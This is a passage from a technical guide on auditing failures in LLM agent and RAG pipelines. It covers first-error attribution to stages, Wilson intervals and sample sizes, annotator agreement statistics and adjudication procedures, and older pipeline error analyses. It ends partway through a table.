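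The same calculation, expressed in runs, shows why correcting extraction rescues more runs than correcting retrieval, even though extraction has fewer first errors. If retrieval had worked in the 24 runs where it failed first, extraction would have succeeded in 21 of them, and writing in about 19 of those 21. Correcting extraction in the 22 runs where it failed first would rescue 20, because only writing could still fail. Correcting writing would rescue all 14 runs where it failed first. So about 53 of the 60 first errors are decisive, and the other seven runs need more than one repair.

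### When stages do not fail independently

Some questions are hard for every stage. If the 24 retrieval failures mostly concern obscure companies with badly formatted accounts, the later stages might have failed on 12 of them even with the right documents. Perfect retrieval would then raise success to only 76.0 percent. A perfect writing stage would raise it further, even though retrieval has the largest share of errors.

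First-error counts cannot show how the later stages would have performed without the first error. Statisticians call a similar problem competing risks, where they observe only the first of several possible events, such as death from one of several causes. *Refutable Exclusion Restrictions in Competing Risks with Categorical Covariates* (2026) cites Tsiatis's 1975 result that very different relationships between the causes can produce exactly the same data on first events.

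The observed data still limit how much fixing one stage could change the success rate. *Bounds for the regression parameters in dependently censored survival models* (2025) uses bounds that Peterson derived in 1976, which are the tightest possible from the observed data alone. By similar reasoning, perfect retrieval might fix none or all of the 24 failed runs assigned to it, so the pipeline's success rate would be between 70 and 82 percent. For extraction, the range is 70 to 81 percent. Perfect writing would give exactly 77 percent, because no later stage can fail. Auditors can narrow the ranges through stage substitution, which means rerunning the later stages on a corrected output, as Ng proposes.

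Errors in real runs cluster. In Rahman and colleagues' software-engineering runs, agents made an error in 40.4 percent of steps that followed an incorrect step, compared with 3.0 percent of steps that followed a correct one. For computer use, the figures were 58.1 and 5.3 percent. Cascades, in which one error causes later ones, would produce this pattern, but so would hard tasks. Fixing the first error removes the later ones only if it caused them.

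Assuming independence also gives wrong answers if a later stage repairs an earlier stage's error. Suppose retrieval missed the right document in 36 runs, but in 12 of them the extraction stage worked out the figure from other documents and the report was correct. Retrieval's stage failure rate is then 18 percent instead of 12. Of the 164 runs in which retrieval worked, 128 succeeded, or 78.0 percent. This is a better estimate of what perfect retrieval would achieve than the product formula's 85.4 percent, which is the overall success rate divided by retrieval's success rate (0.70 / 0.82). Fixing retrieval would gain little from the 12 runs that already succeed.

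Loops make errors harder to count and to assign to stages. If the writing stage can trigger more retrieval, 200 runs might include 500 retrieval calls. If 24 of those calls fail, each in a different run, retrieval fails in 12 percent of runs but only 4.8 percent of calls. A poor request from the writing stage can also cause the next retrieval to fail, so auditors can no longer check the stages for sound input in a fixed order. They can label each pass through the loop separately, or treat the whole loop as one stage and not locate errors within it.

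### How many traces are enough

Even without these problems, 60 failures are a small sample. An interval shows how far a share could plausibly be from its true value. For x errors among n failures, with p = x/n and z = 1.96, the 95 percent Wilson interval is:

$$\frac{p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

The 95 percent confidence interval for retrieval's share of the failures (24 of 60) runs from 29 to 53 percent. The interval is 26 to 49 percent for extraction and 14 to 35 percent for writing.

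The more familiar interval, p ± 1.96 standard errors, is a poor choice for audits of this size because it is too narrow. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated thousands of small evaluations in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* and found that, with 100 questions, its 95 percent intervals contained the true value 92.5 percent of the time. Wilson intervals did well even in much smaller samples, and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also recommends them for yes-or-no data.

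*EAGER* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, March 2026) sorts the failures of three agent systems, AutoGen-Code, RCLAgent and SWE-Agent, by type. It gives percentages without counts. The smallest totals that fit these percentages are 29, 19 and 39 failures, respectively, but multiples of these totals would fit too.

| Failure type | AutoGen-Code (29) | RCLAgent (19) | SWE-Agent (39) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect code | 14 (48.28%) | 0 | 18 (46.15%) |
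| Decomposition error | 10 (34.48%) | 0 | 0 |
| Round limitation | 5 (17.24%) | 1 (5.26%) | 0 |
| Critical trace miss | 0 | 10 (52.63%) | 0 |
| Metrics query error | 0 | 8 (42.11%) | 0 |
| Localization error | 0 | 0 | 11 (28.21%) |
| Editing error | 0 | 0 | 10 (25.64%) |

Zhang, Hong and colleagues conclude that each system's failures are concentrated in a few types. The counts support this. RCLAgent's two main types cover 18 of its 19 failures, with an interval of 75 to 99 percent. The counts don't establish which of the two is more common. One type accounts for 10 of the 19 failures, with an interval of about 32 to 73 percent, and the other for 8, with an interval of about 23 to 64 percent. Even with twice as many failures in the same proportions, the intervals would overlap heavily, at 37 to 68 percent and 28 to 58 percent.

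Overlapping intervals are only a rough guide, because both shares come from the same failures. A more direct test is to take the 18 failures of either type and calculate how often a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as 10 to 8, which is 81 percent of the time. In the invented pipeline, the figure for retrieval against extraction (24 to 22) is 88 percent. Even for retrieval against writing (24 to 14), it is 14 percent, well above the conventional 5 percent threshold. *Finite- and Large-Sample Inference for Ranks using Multinomial Data* (2024) extends such pairwise tests to sets of plausible ranks for each category, and the software package *csranks* (2024) calculates these sets. Because no two stages in the example clearly differ, each could rank first, second or third.

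To have an 80 percent chance of separating two stages with true shares p₁ and p₂ at the 5 percent level, auditors need roughly this many failed traces:

$$n \approx \frac{7.85\,(p_1 + p_2)}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

Telling apart error shares of 40 and 23.3 percent takes about 180 failures. For the shares of RCLAgent's two main error types, it takes about 670. For retrieval and extraction, at 40 and 36.7 percent, it takes about 5,400, which would require almost 2,000 hours from one annotator at 22 minutes per trace. A team would do better to treat those two stages as tied and start with the one that is easier to repair.

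An error type that is absent from a sample of failures may still occur in the pipeline. When none of n failures is of a given type, the usual confidence interval has zero width, as if the type were impossible. The Wilson interval instead has an upper limit of 3.84 / (n + 3.84), which is 6 percent for 60 failures and 17 percent for 19. RCLAgent's count of zero for incorrect code in 19 failures is therefore compatible with one failure in six being of that type. Shen and colleagues use a one-sided version of the interval to decide when a run is lost. They require the upper bound on the chance of success to be below 15 percent, which takes at least 16 restarts without a success.

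All these figures are reliable only if failures are independent and labels are correct. If 20 of the 60 failed questions concern the same company, and the document collection lacks its annual report, those failures are closer to one observation than to 20. Bowyer and colleagues found that the familiar interval also performs badly on small sets of related questions, even with the usual adjustment for their dependence. Sampling one question per company avoids much of the problem. Wrong labels add uncertainty that these intervals don't include, but auditors can partly correct for it if they know how often an annotator errs.

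### What failed runs leave out

Teams often read only failed runs, which is sensible when annotators have little time. A random sample of failed runs is enough to estimate error shares but not stage failure rates, because stages also fail in runs that succeed. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, labelled 1,794 coding-agent runs and found that 71 percent of the successful ones had recovered from at least one error.

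Counting recovered errors precisely requires reading many successful runs. Suppose the auditors also read 35 of the 140 successful runs, chosen at random, and find three in which a later stage made up for a retrieval failure. Scaling up to all 140 gives the 12 hidden failures assumed earlier. But the Wilson interval for 3 of 35 is 3 to 22 percent, or about 4 to 31 of the 140 runs. Adding the 24 known failures gives a range of 14 to 28 percent for retrieval's failure rate.

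Auditors who read only failed runs can also mistake a harmless feature for a cause. Zhao and colleagues found a visible error signal, such as an error message, in 72 percent of failed runs and 74 percent of successful ones. But agents responded to at least one signal before recovery became impossible in 92 percent of successful runs, compared with 37 percent of failed ones. Improving how agents respond to these signals is therefore more promising than preventing the errors behind them, but an auditor would need the successful runs to see that.

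### Weighting errors by severity

In a simple count, a misspelled name and an invented profit figure have equal weight. If annotators rate severity separately, as they did for TRAIL, a team can give serious errors more weight. In the hypothetical pipeline, suppose the annotators rate 6 of the 24 retrieval failures, 10 of the 22 extraction failures and 11 of the 14 writing failures as serious. Each minor failure counts as 1.

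| Stage | Minor | Serious | Score if serious = 1 | Score if serious = 5 | Score if serious = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 18 | 6 | 24 | 48 | 78 |
| Extraction | 12 | 10 | 22 | 62 | 112 |
| Writing | 3 | 11 | 14 | 58 | 113 |

Retrieval ranks first if a serious failure is given less than 1.5 times the weight of a minor one, extraction if the weight is between 1.5 and 9 times, and writing if it is more than 9 times. The right weight depends on how the errors affect the people who use the reports, so the audit alone isn't enough to determine it.

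Zhao and colleagues found a similar reversal when they examined the steps agents wasted after a run could no longer be saved. The most common behaviour was running checks that could not change the outcome, in 28 percent of failed runs, followed by repairing the wrong problem, in 24 percent. But repairing the wrong problem took up 39 percent of all wasted steps, and the checks only 15 percent. Wasted steps are a fair measure for a team worried about computing bills, but they indicate little about harm to users, since an agent that gives up at once wastes almost no steps and still leaves the task undone.

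A team that publishes only a weighted score hides its choice of weights. If the team also reports the number of minor and serious errors at each stage, and the weights at which the ranking of stages changes, readers who would weight the errors differently can rank the stages themselves.

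## How consistently a small panel labels errors

Error counts depend partly on who reads the traces. If one annotator finds 22 extraction failures in the invented pipeline and another finds 12 in the same traces, the developers learn little from either count. Agreement statistics measure such differences, and a careful annotation procedure can reduce them, but annotators who agree can still be wrong.

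### Raw agreement and kappa

Raw agreement is the share of traces that two annotators label the same way. Cohen's kappa, the best-known version of the statistic, corrects this share for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here, $p_o$ is the raw agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each annotator uses each label. Kappa is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that the annotators achieved. It is negative if they agree less often than expected by chance.

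The same raw agreement can produce very different kappas. Suppose two annotators read 100 traces, decide whether each of two categories applies, and agree on 94 traces for each category.

| | Common category | Rare category |
|---|---|---|
| Both say yes | 47 | 4 |
| Both say no | 47 | 90 |
| Only the first annotator says yes | 3 | 3 |
| Only the second annotator says yes | 3 | 3 |
| Raw agreement | 94% | 94% |
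| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 87% |
| Kappa | 0.88 | 0.54 |

Each annotator applies the common category to 50 traces, so chance agreement is 0.50 × 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.50, and kappa is (0.94 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.88. Each applies the rare category to 7 traces, so chance agreement is 0.07 × 0.07 + 0.93 × 0.93 = 0.87, because two people who nearly always say no will nearly always agree. Kappa is (0.94 − 0.87) / (1 − 0.87) = 0.54.

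Cohen's kappa can be low even when annotators agree on most items, if one label is much more common than the others. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* calls this the paradox of Cohen's kappa and finds that Gwet's AC1, another agreement statistic, is affected much less. In *VABench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that act in physical space, three annotators were unanimous on one criterion for 97.41 percent of episodes, but their kappa was only 0.723. The paper considers this an understatement of their agreement.

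For an error audit, though, the low kappa is a useful warning. In the invented example, 10 traces received the rare category from at least one annotator, but only 4 received it from both. The 90 traces that neither annotator put in the category are little help to a developer looking for the errors. AC1 is 0.93 for the rare category, higher than the 0.88 for the common one, so a developer relying on it would miss the problem.

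A kappa for a rare category is also imprecise. With 100 traces, the 95 percent interval is roughly 0.2 to 0.9 for the rare category and 0.8 to 0.97 for the common one. If both annotators had said yes to one of the six disputed traces, the rare category's kappa would have been 0.64.

Kappa can also obscure differences in how many errors each annotator reports, which matter to the audit. Suppose the first annotator had said yes to all six disputed traces in the rare category. Kappa would barely change, at 0.55, but the first annotator would report 10 errors and the second 4. Auditors should therefore publish each annotator's counts alongside kappa.

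### More annotators and more labels

Fleiss' kappa is for panels of any fixed size, usually three or more annotators. It counts agreement by pairs, so if two of three annotators blame extraction and the other blames writing, one of the three pairs agrees. It estimates chance agreement from all annotators' pooled labels, while Cohen's kappa uses each annotator's own rates. This usually makes little difference. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008) gives an example with two annotators and 70 percent raw agreement, in which chance-corrected agreement is 0.341 with pooled rates and 0.348 with separate ones.

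Krippendorff's alpha compares the disagreement observed with the disagreement expected by chance. It can handle missing labels, so it suits a team whose members each read a different selection of traces. It can also give larger disagreements more weight, so that on a severity scale from 1 to 4, for example, a 1 against a 4 counts for more than a 1 against a 2.

Cohen's and Fleiss' kappas both require each annotator to choose exactly one category per item, but many rubrics allow several. Suppose one annotator labels an extracted line "wrong period" and "wrong quantity", and another labels it only "wrong period". Auditors who compare exact sets of labels would count this as a disagreement, while those who use proportional overlap would count it as half an agreement, because the annotators share one of the two categories they used. Treating each category as a separate yes-or-no question is the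 most informative option, because it shows the team that the annotators agree on "wrong period" and disagree on "wrong quantity", and so which rubric entry to reread.

Teams that want a single figure can combine these questions. Moons and Vandervieren (2025), in *Measuring agreement among several raters*, extend Fleiss' kappa to multiple labels by adding up the agreement beyond chance over all categories, then dividing by the total possible. For the common and rare categories in the table, this gives (0.44 + 0.07) / (0.50 + 0.13) = 0.81, which does not show that the rare category's kappa is only 0.54. In a chapter on annotation, Artstein warns that overall coefficients can hide such variation, and recommends using agreement studies to explore the data as well as to accept or reject a set of categories.

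### Agreement on where the error is

In a pipeline with three stages, the location of an error can be treated like any other category, and kappa works as usual. But two people would almost never pick the same step by chance in an agent run with 100 steps, so kappa is close to raw agreement. For example, when the annotators for *TRAJDEBUG* looked for the critical step in failed coding runs, their pairwise agreement was 66.7 percent and their kappa was 0.67.

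People often disagree about which step in a long trace caused the failure. For *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 22 computer science students searched failed runs, averaging 156 steps, for the earliest decisive error that the system never repaired. In 310 pairs of independent labels, the students blamed the same agent 66.1 percent of the time and the same step 40.3 percent. Accepting answers up to five steps apart raised agreement on the step only to 50.3 percent. In almost two thirds of the disagreements, the labels were more than 20 steps apart, so students who disagreed were usually pointing to different events.

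Studies differ on whether an error's location or its type is harder to label. On customer-service tasks, the *TRAJDEBUG* annotators had a kappa of 0.91 for the critical step but only 0.41 for the error category. In *CUADebug* (2026), a study of agents that operate a computer, two annotators agreed more often on the broad category (94.6 percent of cases) than on the step (85.8 percent). Broad categories are easier to agree on than narrow ones, and the *CUADebug* annotators could also see an automatic debugger's proposed diagnosis.

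Reviewers sometimes disagree because the rubric is unclear. In *CUA-SWE* (2026), two reviewers labelled 32 runs of agents repairing software. They agreed on 31 when asked whether the agent had edited code before making a relevant observation, but on only 15 when asked whether a repair was wrong or incomplete. Many disagreements over such stage labels were between "not observed" and "unknown", which a clearer rule might have settled. The paper reports its stage labels as exploratory.

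### What counts as good agreement

Many papers describe kappa values in words. On Landis and Koch's 1977 scale, values from 0.61 to 0.80 are "substantial" and higher values are "almost perfect". These boundaries are conventions, and researchers apply them inconsistently. *TRAJDEBUG* describes a kappa of 0.41 as "fair", although it is "moderate" on the 1977 scale, and Zhao and colleagues describe a range of 0.78 to 0.94 as "substantial". Artstein and Poesio mention an accepted threshold of 0.67, but point out that the same data can fall above or below it depending on the choice between pooled and separate rates.

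They also describe labels as reliable if annotators agree enough for the purpose of the study. An audit is meant to help choose a repair, so its auditors can rank the stages using each annotator's labels separately. A kappa of 0.6 may be enough if extraction ranks first by a wide margin for every annotator, while even 0.8 may be too low if the rankings differ. *VABench* includes a similar check, recalculating its results twice, first counting a criterion only if all three annotators marked it, then counting it if any of them did.

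### Three annotators and 536 failures

*Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives unusually detailed agreement figures for the labelled failures used to test its repair methods. Three annotators with software-engineering backgrounds practised on reference examples, then independently labelled 536 failed runs of three multi-agent systems on web tasks. For each run, they chose every category that applied from a list of four and named one as primary. They also marked the earliest node with an actionable error connected to the failure. A node is a recorded event: an agent's action, a tool call, a tool's result or the final answer.

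| Judgement | Fleiss' kappa | Agreement between pairs | All three agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of node | 0.811 | 94.0% | 91.0% |
| Exact node | not defined | not given | 73.9% |
| Primary category | 0.622 | 89.9% | 85.6% |
| Exact set of categories | 0.574 | 64.7% | 52.2% |
| Task constraint violated | 0.696 | 93.9% | 90.9% |
| Repeated or stalled progress | 0.374 | 79.2% | 68.8% |
| Unresolved runtime condition | 0.718 | 86.2% | 79.3% |
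| Plan, action and outcome inconsistent | 0.688 | 88.4% | 82.6% |

Luan and colleagues give no kappa for the exact node because each run has its own nodes, so there is no shared set of categories for calculating chance agreement. At least two annotators chose the same node in 95.9 percent of runs. These location figures are encouraging for an audit that counts errors by stage.

The exact sets of categories matched much less often, partly because annotators had to agree on all four yes-or-no decisions. They disagreed more often about runtime conditions than about violated constraints, yet the kappa for runtime conditions was slightly higher. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, which would be high for violated constraints because the final labels include one in 439 of the 536 runs.

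Annotators were least consistent in labelling repeated or stalled progress. If an agent retries a failed action, one annotator may see a lack of progress while another sees a normal response to an unsolved problem. Luan and colleagues' guidance explicitly counts repetition only after the trace has shown that the current plan cannot succeed. A first failure or one justified retry is not enough, and an unsolved problem without repetition belongs under runtime conditions. They leave broader independent relabelling to future work, so it's unclear how well this rule would work for new annotators.

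### Describing an error before naming it

Fixed categories may themselves cause some of the disagreement. Atla, which offers error-detection tools for AI agents, tested this in *What works (and what doesn’t) when automating error analysis* (2025). Expert annotators reviewed about 700 steps in about 50 failed traces from Tau-Bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks. They marked the faulty steps under both methods tested, but in one they wrote a free-text critique of each faulty step, and in the other they chose error types from a fixed taxonomy.

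Krippendorff's alpha was 0.865 for the location of errors but 0.094 for the fixed error types, which is barely better than chance. When Atla classified the free-text critiques afterwards, alpha was 0.759. Atla concludes that annotators often see the same problem but label it differently, and recommends keeping critiques separate from labelling.

Atla's experiment was small, and the company has a commercial interest in alternatives to fixed taxonomies. Atla doesn't report how many annotators took part, what the taxonomy was, or who classified the critiques. If one person or model classified them all, the 0.759 leaves out any disagreement there would have been between several classifiers. The taxonomy may also have been poor. Luan and colleagues' annotators, who had only four categories and had practised using them, reached a kappa of 0.622 for the primary category.

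With little extra work, an audit team could have annotators write a sentence about each error before choosing its category. If two annotators write similar sentences but choose different categories, the rubric probably needs work. If they describe different errors, the annotators should go back to the trace.

### A procedure for a small panel

In the invented pipeline, the auditors used 20 of the 60 failures for open coding. Suppose two annotators will label the other 40. They first practise on the 20 traces they have already read, comparing answers as they go. The practice labels don't count towards the agreement figure, because the annotators helped write the rubric from the same traces.

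The annotators then label 15 of the remaining traces independently. For each label, they record their evidence and whether they are certain, as annotators did for *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), a benchmark of failures in multi-agent systems. They then discuss their disagreements and revise the rubric. Finally, they label the last 25 traces independently under the revised rubric and publish their agreement on those 25. They also relabel the earlier 15 so that the same rules apply to all 40.

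The test needs fresh traces because annotators may remember their decisions about the old ones. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) shows how hard it can be to interpret a second round on the same material. Two annotators judged whether AI agents had followed company policy in 120 customer-service conversations, and disagreed on 42. They held a single meeting to align their criteria, planned in advance so that they could not keep revising until the figures looked good. They decided that an agent had complied if it corrected its own mistake before the conversation ended, then judged all 120 again.

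Disagreements fell to 31, and raw agreement rose from 65.0 to 74.2 percent. AC1 rose from 0.315 to 0.595, but kappa fell slightly, from 0.317 to 0.306. Both annotators now judged most conversations compliant, which raised kappa's estimate of chance agreement from about 49 to 63 percent. The meeting may have clarified the policy rule or made both annotators more lenient. An audit team in this position should look at the conversations either annotator still marked as violations, since those are the errors it wants to count.

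A sample of 25 traces gives only a rough idea of agreement. If the annotators agree on the stage in 20 of them, the 95 percent Wilson interval for the agreement rate is 61 to 91 percent. In larger audits, a second annotator may only need to label part of the sample. For *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), a second person independently labelled 30 percent of three agents' runs, chosen to cover every type of task. Kappa ranged from 0.77 to 0.88 for whether a run had completed its task. An audit would need separate figures for the stage and type of error, which may be harder to agree on.

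The remaining disagreements go to adjudication. A majority vote is quick, and the *MemTrace* panel used one for most disputes. The annotators for *Seeing the Whole Elephant* had to discuss each case until everyone agreed. Luan and colleagues gave a fourth annotator the full trace, the three sets of labels and the authority to overrule them all. In 214 runs, two annotators gave identical complete labels and the third differed. The fourth kept the majority's label in 124 of these runs, chose the third annotator's in 48 and wrote a new one in 42. A majority vote would have produced a different label in 42 percent of these runs, though sometimes the two labels differed in only one category. It isn't known whether the fourth annotator was right more often than the majority.

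Another option is to discard traces that nobody can settle. Zhang, Feng and colleagues removed 60 of 1,200 runs because of unresolved ambiguity, invalid labels or inadequate evidence. That makes sense for a benchmark, which needs a dependable answer for each run, but in an audit it would bias the counts towards errors that are easy to label. It is better for an audit to keep such traces and label them "undecided".

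Annotators can still drift after the rubric is final. To check for this, they can relabel some early traces blind. The team should compare the new labels with each annotator's original labels, because adjudication may have changed the final ones. Rules can also change late. During adjudication, Im's annotators added a rule about customers who confirm a request and then end the conversation. They applied it to all seven such conversations and wrote down their reasons.

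### One expert instead of a panel

Husain and Shankar prefer to give one domain expert the final say. In *What's a minimum viable evaluation setup?* (2025), they recommend spending 30 minutes reading 20 to 50 outputs after every significant change to a system. A panel could not meet, disagree and revise its rubric in that time. Husain and Shankar accept that organisations working across several domains may need more annotators, who should then measure their agreement.

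A single expert may also be more accurate than a panel. In the invented pipeline, an accountant would know that a headcount on 30 June can be a year-end figure. On a panel of three, two software developers might both mark it as an error and outvote the accountant. Adding less knowledgeable people makes it possible to report a kappa but can make the labels worse.

A team that relies on one expert cannot tell the expert's habits from the system's faults. If the expert is an accountant who treats every missing date as an extraction error, extraction will look weak in every audit. Comparisons over time may still be sound, because the same habit affects both audits, but comparisons between stages may not be. Having the expert relabel the same traces would not expose the problem, because a person can apply an odd rule consistently.

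As a compromise, the expert can label all 40 remaining traces while a second person independently labels 12 of them. At 22 minutes per trace, the second person's work adds less than five hours. If they agree on 10 of the 12, the Wilson interval for their agreement rate is 55 to 95 percent. That is too wide to establish that the labels are reliable, but comparing the 12 traces could easily show that the second person has a different idea of what an extraction error is. The expert can then decide the final labels, with the disagreements kept on record.

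A team still needs a panel if it wants to publish error shares or compare its pipeline with another team's, because otherwise readers can't tell how much the results depend on one person's judgment.

### Ambiguous cases and careless labels

Two annotators may disagree because one was careless or because the case has more than one reasonable answer. More training can help with carelessness but not with ambiguity.

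*Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate errors caused by task ambiguity from other errors in labels produced by language models. Xu and colleagues gave two graduate students 40 items from each of four educational tasks with ordered categories, such as rating a sentence's grammar on four levels. The students had not produced the reference labels, and they worked without a time limit, in two short rounds, to reduce mistakes from fatigue. Xu and colleagues treated the students' remaining errors as a sign of ambiguity in the task.

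Their formula takes the rate at which people make a given type of error, *h*, and the model's rate, *m*. It attributes this much of the model's error rate to the task:

$$\frac{h}{h+m} \times m$$

If people are off by one level on 20 percent of items and the model is off by one level on 30 percent, the task accounts for 12 of the model's 30 percentage points, and the other 18 count as the model's own errors. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-5 made fewer errors than GPT-3.5. Nearly all the reduction was in the model's own errors, while the part attributed to the task changed by less than one percentage point.

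The formula itself produces some of that stability. In the example, if a better model lowered the error rate from 30 to 20 percent, the task's part would fall only from 12 to 10 points while the model's own part would fall from 18 to 10, whatever caused the improvement. The formula also uses only overall error rates, so it attributes some errors to the task even if the people and the model made errors on entirely different items.

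The two students' rankings of how unclear the tasks were matched the pattern of errors, which gives the method some independent support. But Xu and colleagues tested it only on ordered, single-label tasks, and most error categories have no order. An audit team can still bring in two new annotators. If they split over the same traces as the original panel, the trace or the rubric is probably ambiguous, but if only one person differs from everyone else, that person may have made a mistake.

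*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had three experienced AI practitioners read 289 failed runs and mark every step that had contributed to failure. Of the steps that anyone marked, all three marked 16.2 percent, exactly two marked 27.8 percent and only one marked 56.1 percent. The paper argues that many failures have several plausible causes, depending on what the reader thinks the system should have done. For example, one analyst may expect agents to search the web first, while another may accept starting with code. The paper therefore keeps the disagreement, ranking steps by how many annotators marked them instead of forcing a single answer.

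They deliberately gave the annotators no guidance on which strategies were acceptable, so the study doesn't show how much disagreement a stricter rubric would remove. Luan and colleagues' annotators, who had a rule for choosing one node per run, agreed far more often, but they labeled different runs and answered a narrower question. When only one person marked a step, that label could also have been careless, or the other two could have missed an error. To help distinguish these cases, each annotator in the study by In, Kim and colleagues wrote down why the step was wrong and what the agent should have done.

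Reasons like these can expose a gap in the system's design. If the invented pipeline's writing stage receives a list with contradictory headcounts, one annotator might blame the stage for ignoring the contradiction, while the other points out that it was prompted only to restate the list. The developers have never decided what the stage should do with contradictory facts. A majority vote would settle the label, but the developers wouldn't learn from it that they need to make this decision.

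### When annotators agree on the wrong label

Artstein and Poesio point out that two witnesses can share a prejudice and both be wrong. Luan and colleagues' data suggest how often something similar might happen in an audit. Three annotators agreed on the complete label for 210 runs, and a fourth changed 23 of those labels. The fourth also added "repeated or stalled progress" to 86 runs where none of the three had chosen it, and removed "task constraint violated" from 16 runs where all three had chosen it. The agreement figures can't show whether the fourth annotator was right. If so, the panel had a shared blind spot that no vote could have corrected. If not, the dataset's final labels are wrong in those places.

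Shared training can cause such mistakes, so it helps to test the rubric on people who did not write it. *ATBench* (2026), a benchmark of unsafe agent behaviour, did this by giving three graduate students the full definitions and comparing their labels for 50 runs with the benchmark's final ones. The labels matched 84.7 percent of the time on the source of the risk, but only 67.3 percent on the type of failure, where the categories are closer in meaning.

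A shared draft can also make agreement look better than it is. Zhao and colleagues had a language model draft labels for each run, then had two people check and finalise the same draft. The kappas of 0.78 to 0.94 may partly reflect how readily both people accepted the model's labels. A team that uses drafts could have both annotators label some traces without them to see whether agreement falls.

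Discussion inflates agreement even more, so agreement figures need to come from labels made before adjudication, as in *CUA-SWE*. Its adjudicators examined 110 differences between the two reviewers and changed 17 of the primary reviewer's labels. The primary reviewer may have been right in the other 93 cases, or the adjudicators may have deferred to that reviewer. The second reviewer had also seen summaries of earlier results, so the two sets of labels were not fully independent.

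Authors often label their own systems or experiments. Im, for example, was one of two annotators, and the other was a colleague at the same company. To limit bias, Im removed the experimental condition, the agent's model and the automatic evaluators' verdicts from the material they read. But an audit team can't hide a stage from the person who built it. The developer of the extraction stage knows what its prompt was meant to achieve and may read its output charitably. At least one annotator should therefore have built none of the stages.

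To check whether a label is correct, the team needs evidence from outside the panel. The annual report provides it for the manufacturer's headcount, but no document shows whether the writing stage should have detected a contradiction in its list.

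## Audits of pipelines with fixed stages

When a pipeline always runs the same stages in the same order, an annotator knows what each stage should produce and where to find its output. This makes such pipelines among the easiest systems to audit, and one detailed audit predates large language models by more than a decade.

### The earliest module that blocked the answer

Moldovan, Paşca and colleagues (2003), in *Performance Issues and Error Analysis in an Open-Domain Question Answering System*, examined a system that answered short questions from about a million documents. It ran ten modules in sequence. Five analysed the question, two retrieved passages, and three extracted and formatted the answer. The researchers tested the system on 1,460 questions from public evaluations and inspected its internal traces. For each failure, they looked for the earliest module that prevented a correct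 answer.

| Module | Task | Error share |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Keyword preprocessing | Correct spelling and word division | 1.9% |
| 2. Question representation | Parse the question | 5.2% |
| 3. Expected answer type | Decide whether to look for a person, a place, a price and so on | 36.4% |
| 4. Keyword selection | Choose the words to search for | 8.9% |
| 5. Keyword expansion | Add synonyms and other forms | 25.7% |
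| 6. Retrieval | Fetch passages that contain the keywords | 1.6% |
| 7. Passage filtering | Discard unsuitable passages | 1.6% |
| 8. Candidate identification | Find possible answers in the passages | 8.0% |
| 9. Answer ranking | Put the best candidate first | 6.3% |
| 10. Answer formulation | Cut the answer to 50 characters | 4.4% |

One question asked in what area of the world the Six Day War took place. Module 3 treated "area" as a measurement, so the later modules searched for quantities instead of place names. Another question asked for the murder rate in Windsor, Ontario. Module 5 did not add "homicide" to the search, and the system missed a passage about the city's three homicides.

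Moldovan and colleagues call this analysis straightforward for a serial chain, where the weakest module controls overall performance. An annotator can check each module's output in order, starting at module 1, and stop at the first one that makes the answer impossible to find. The paper doesn't report how many people did this or how often they agreed. But modules 3 and 5 account for so many more errors than the others that they would probably remain the top two even with moderate disagreement.

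Those two modules also depend more than any others on WordNet, a database of words and the relations between them. A better database might have reduced both kinds of error, which appear from the table to need separate repairs. Several stages of an LLM pipeline often use the same language model, so auditors should note what the weak stages share before planning a repair for each.

A component can cause few errors and still be important. The system's named entity recogniser picked out people, places and other names in the retrieved passages. It caused only 3.1 percent of the errors, but when Moldovan and colleagues switched it off, the system's score fell to 32 percent of its usual value. Error shares show where a system fails while all its components are running, so a developer who took the 3.1 percent as a reason to install a cheaper recogniser could make the system much worse.

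### Why feedback loops complicate the analysis

The ten-module chain was a simplified version of the full system, which had three feedback loops. The first loop dropped a keyword and searched again if a search returned too few passages, and added a keyword if it returned too many. The second loop replaced keywords with related words when the system could not connect the question to the passages. The third used a logic prover to check whether the text supported the answer, and started another search if the proof failed.

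In the serial version, the missing synonym in the Windsor question is clearly the earliest blocking error. In the full version, the second loop might add "homicide" on a later attempt, in which case the original omission blocks nothing. If the later attempt also fails, the annotator must decide whether the earliest blocking error was the original omission, the check that should have started the loop, or the choice of replacement words.

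Moldovan and colleagues published error shares only for the serial version. For the loops, they measured how much each one improved the system's average score. A question scores 1 point if the correct answer comes first, half a point if it comes second, and so on down to a fifth of a point for fifth place. The average rose from 0.421 to 0.468 after they added the first loop, 0.542 after the second and 0.572 after the third. The second loop, which supplies related words, brought the largest gain, as expected from the large error share for keyword expansion. However, they added the loops in only one order, and another order might have produced different gains.

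### A retrieval pipeline with four stages

Many current pipelines use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model answers questions from documents that the system retrieves. In *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025) built a RAG pipeline with four stages. Chunking splits the documents into short passages, retrieval finds the eight closest to the question, reranking keeps the best five, and generation writes an answer from them.

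The researchers ran the pipeline on questions about finance, law and medicine, and a language model compared the answers with reference answers. They then labelled 406 of the answers the model had marked as wrong, and confirmed 377 as errors. They did all the labelling themselves because they thought annotators had to understand how every stage worked. For each error, they chose the earliest stage that behaved wrongly, then one or more of 16 error types within that stage.

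| Stage | Error types | Errors | Error share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chunking | Passages too small; passages too large; passages separated from their context | 77 | 20.4% | 17–25% |
| Retrieval | Relevant passage missed; passages only loosely related; keywords match but meaning does not | 161 | 42.7% | 38–48% |
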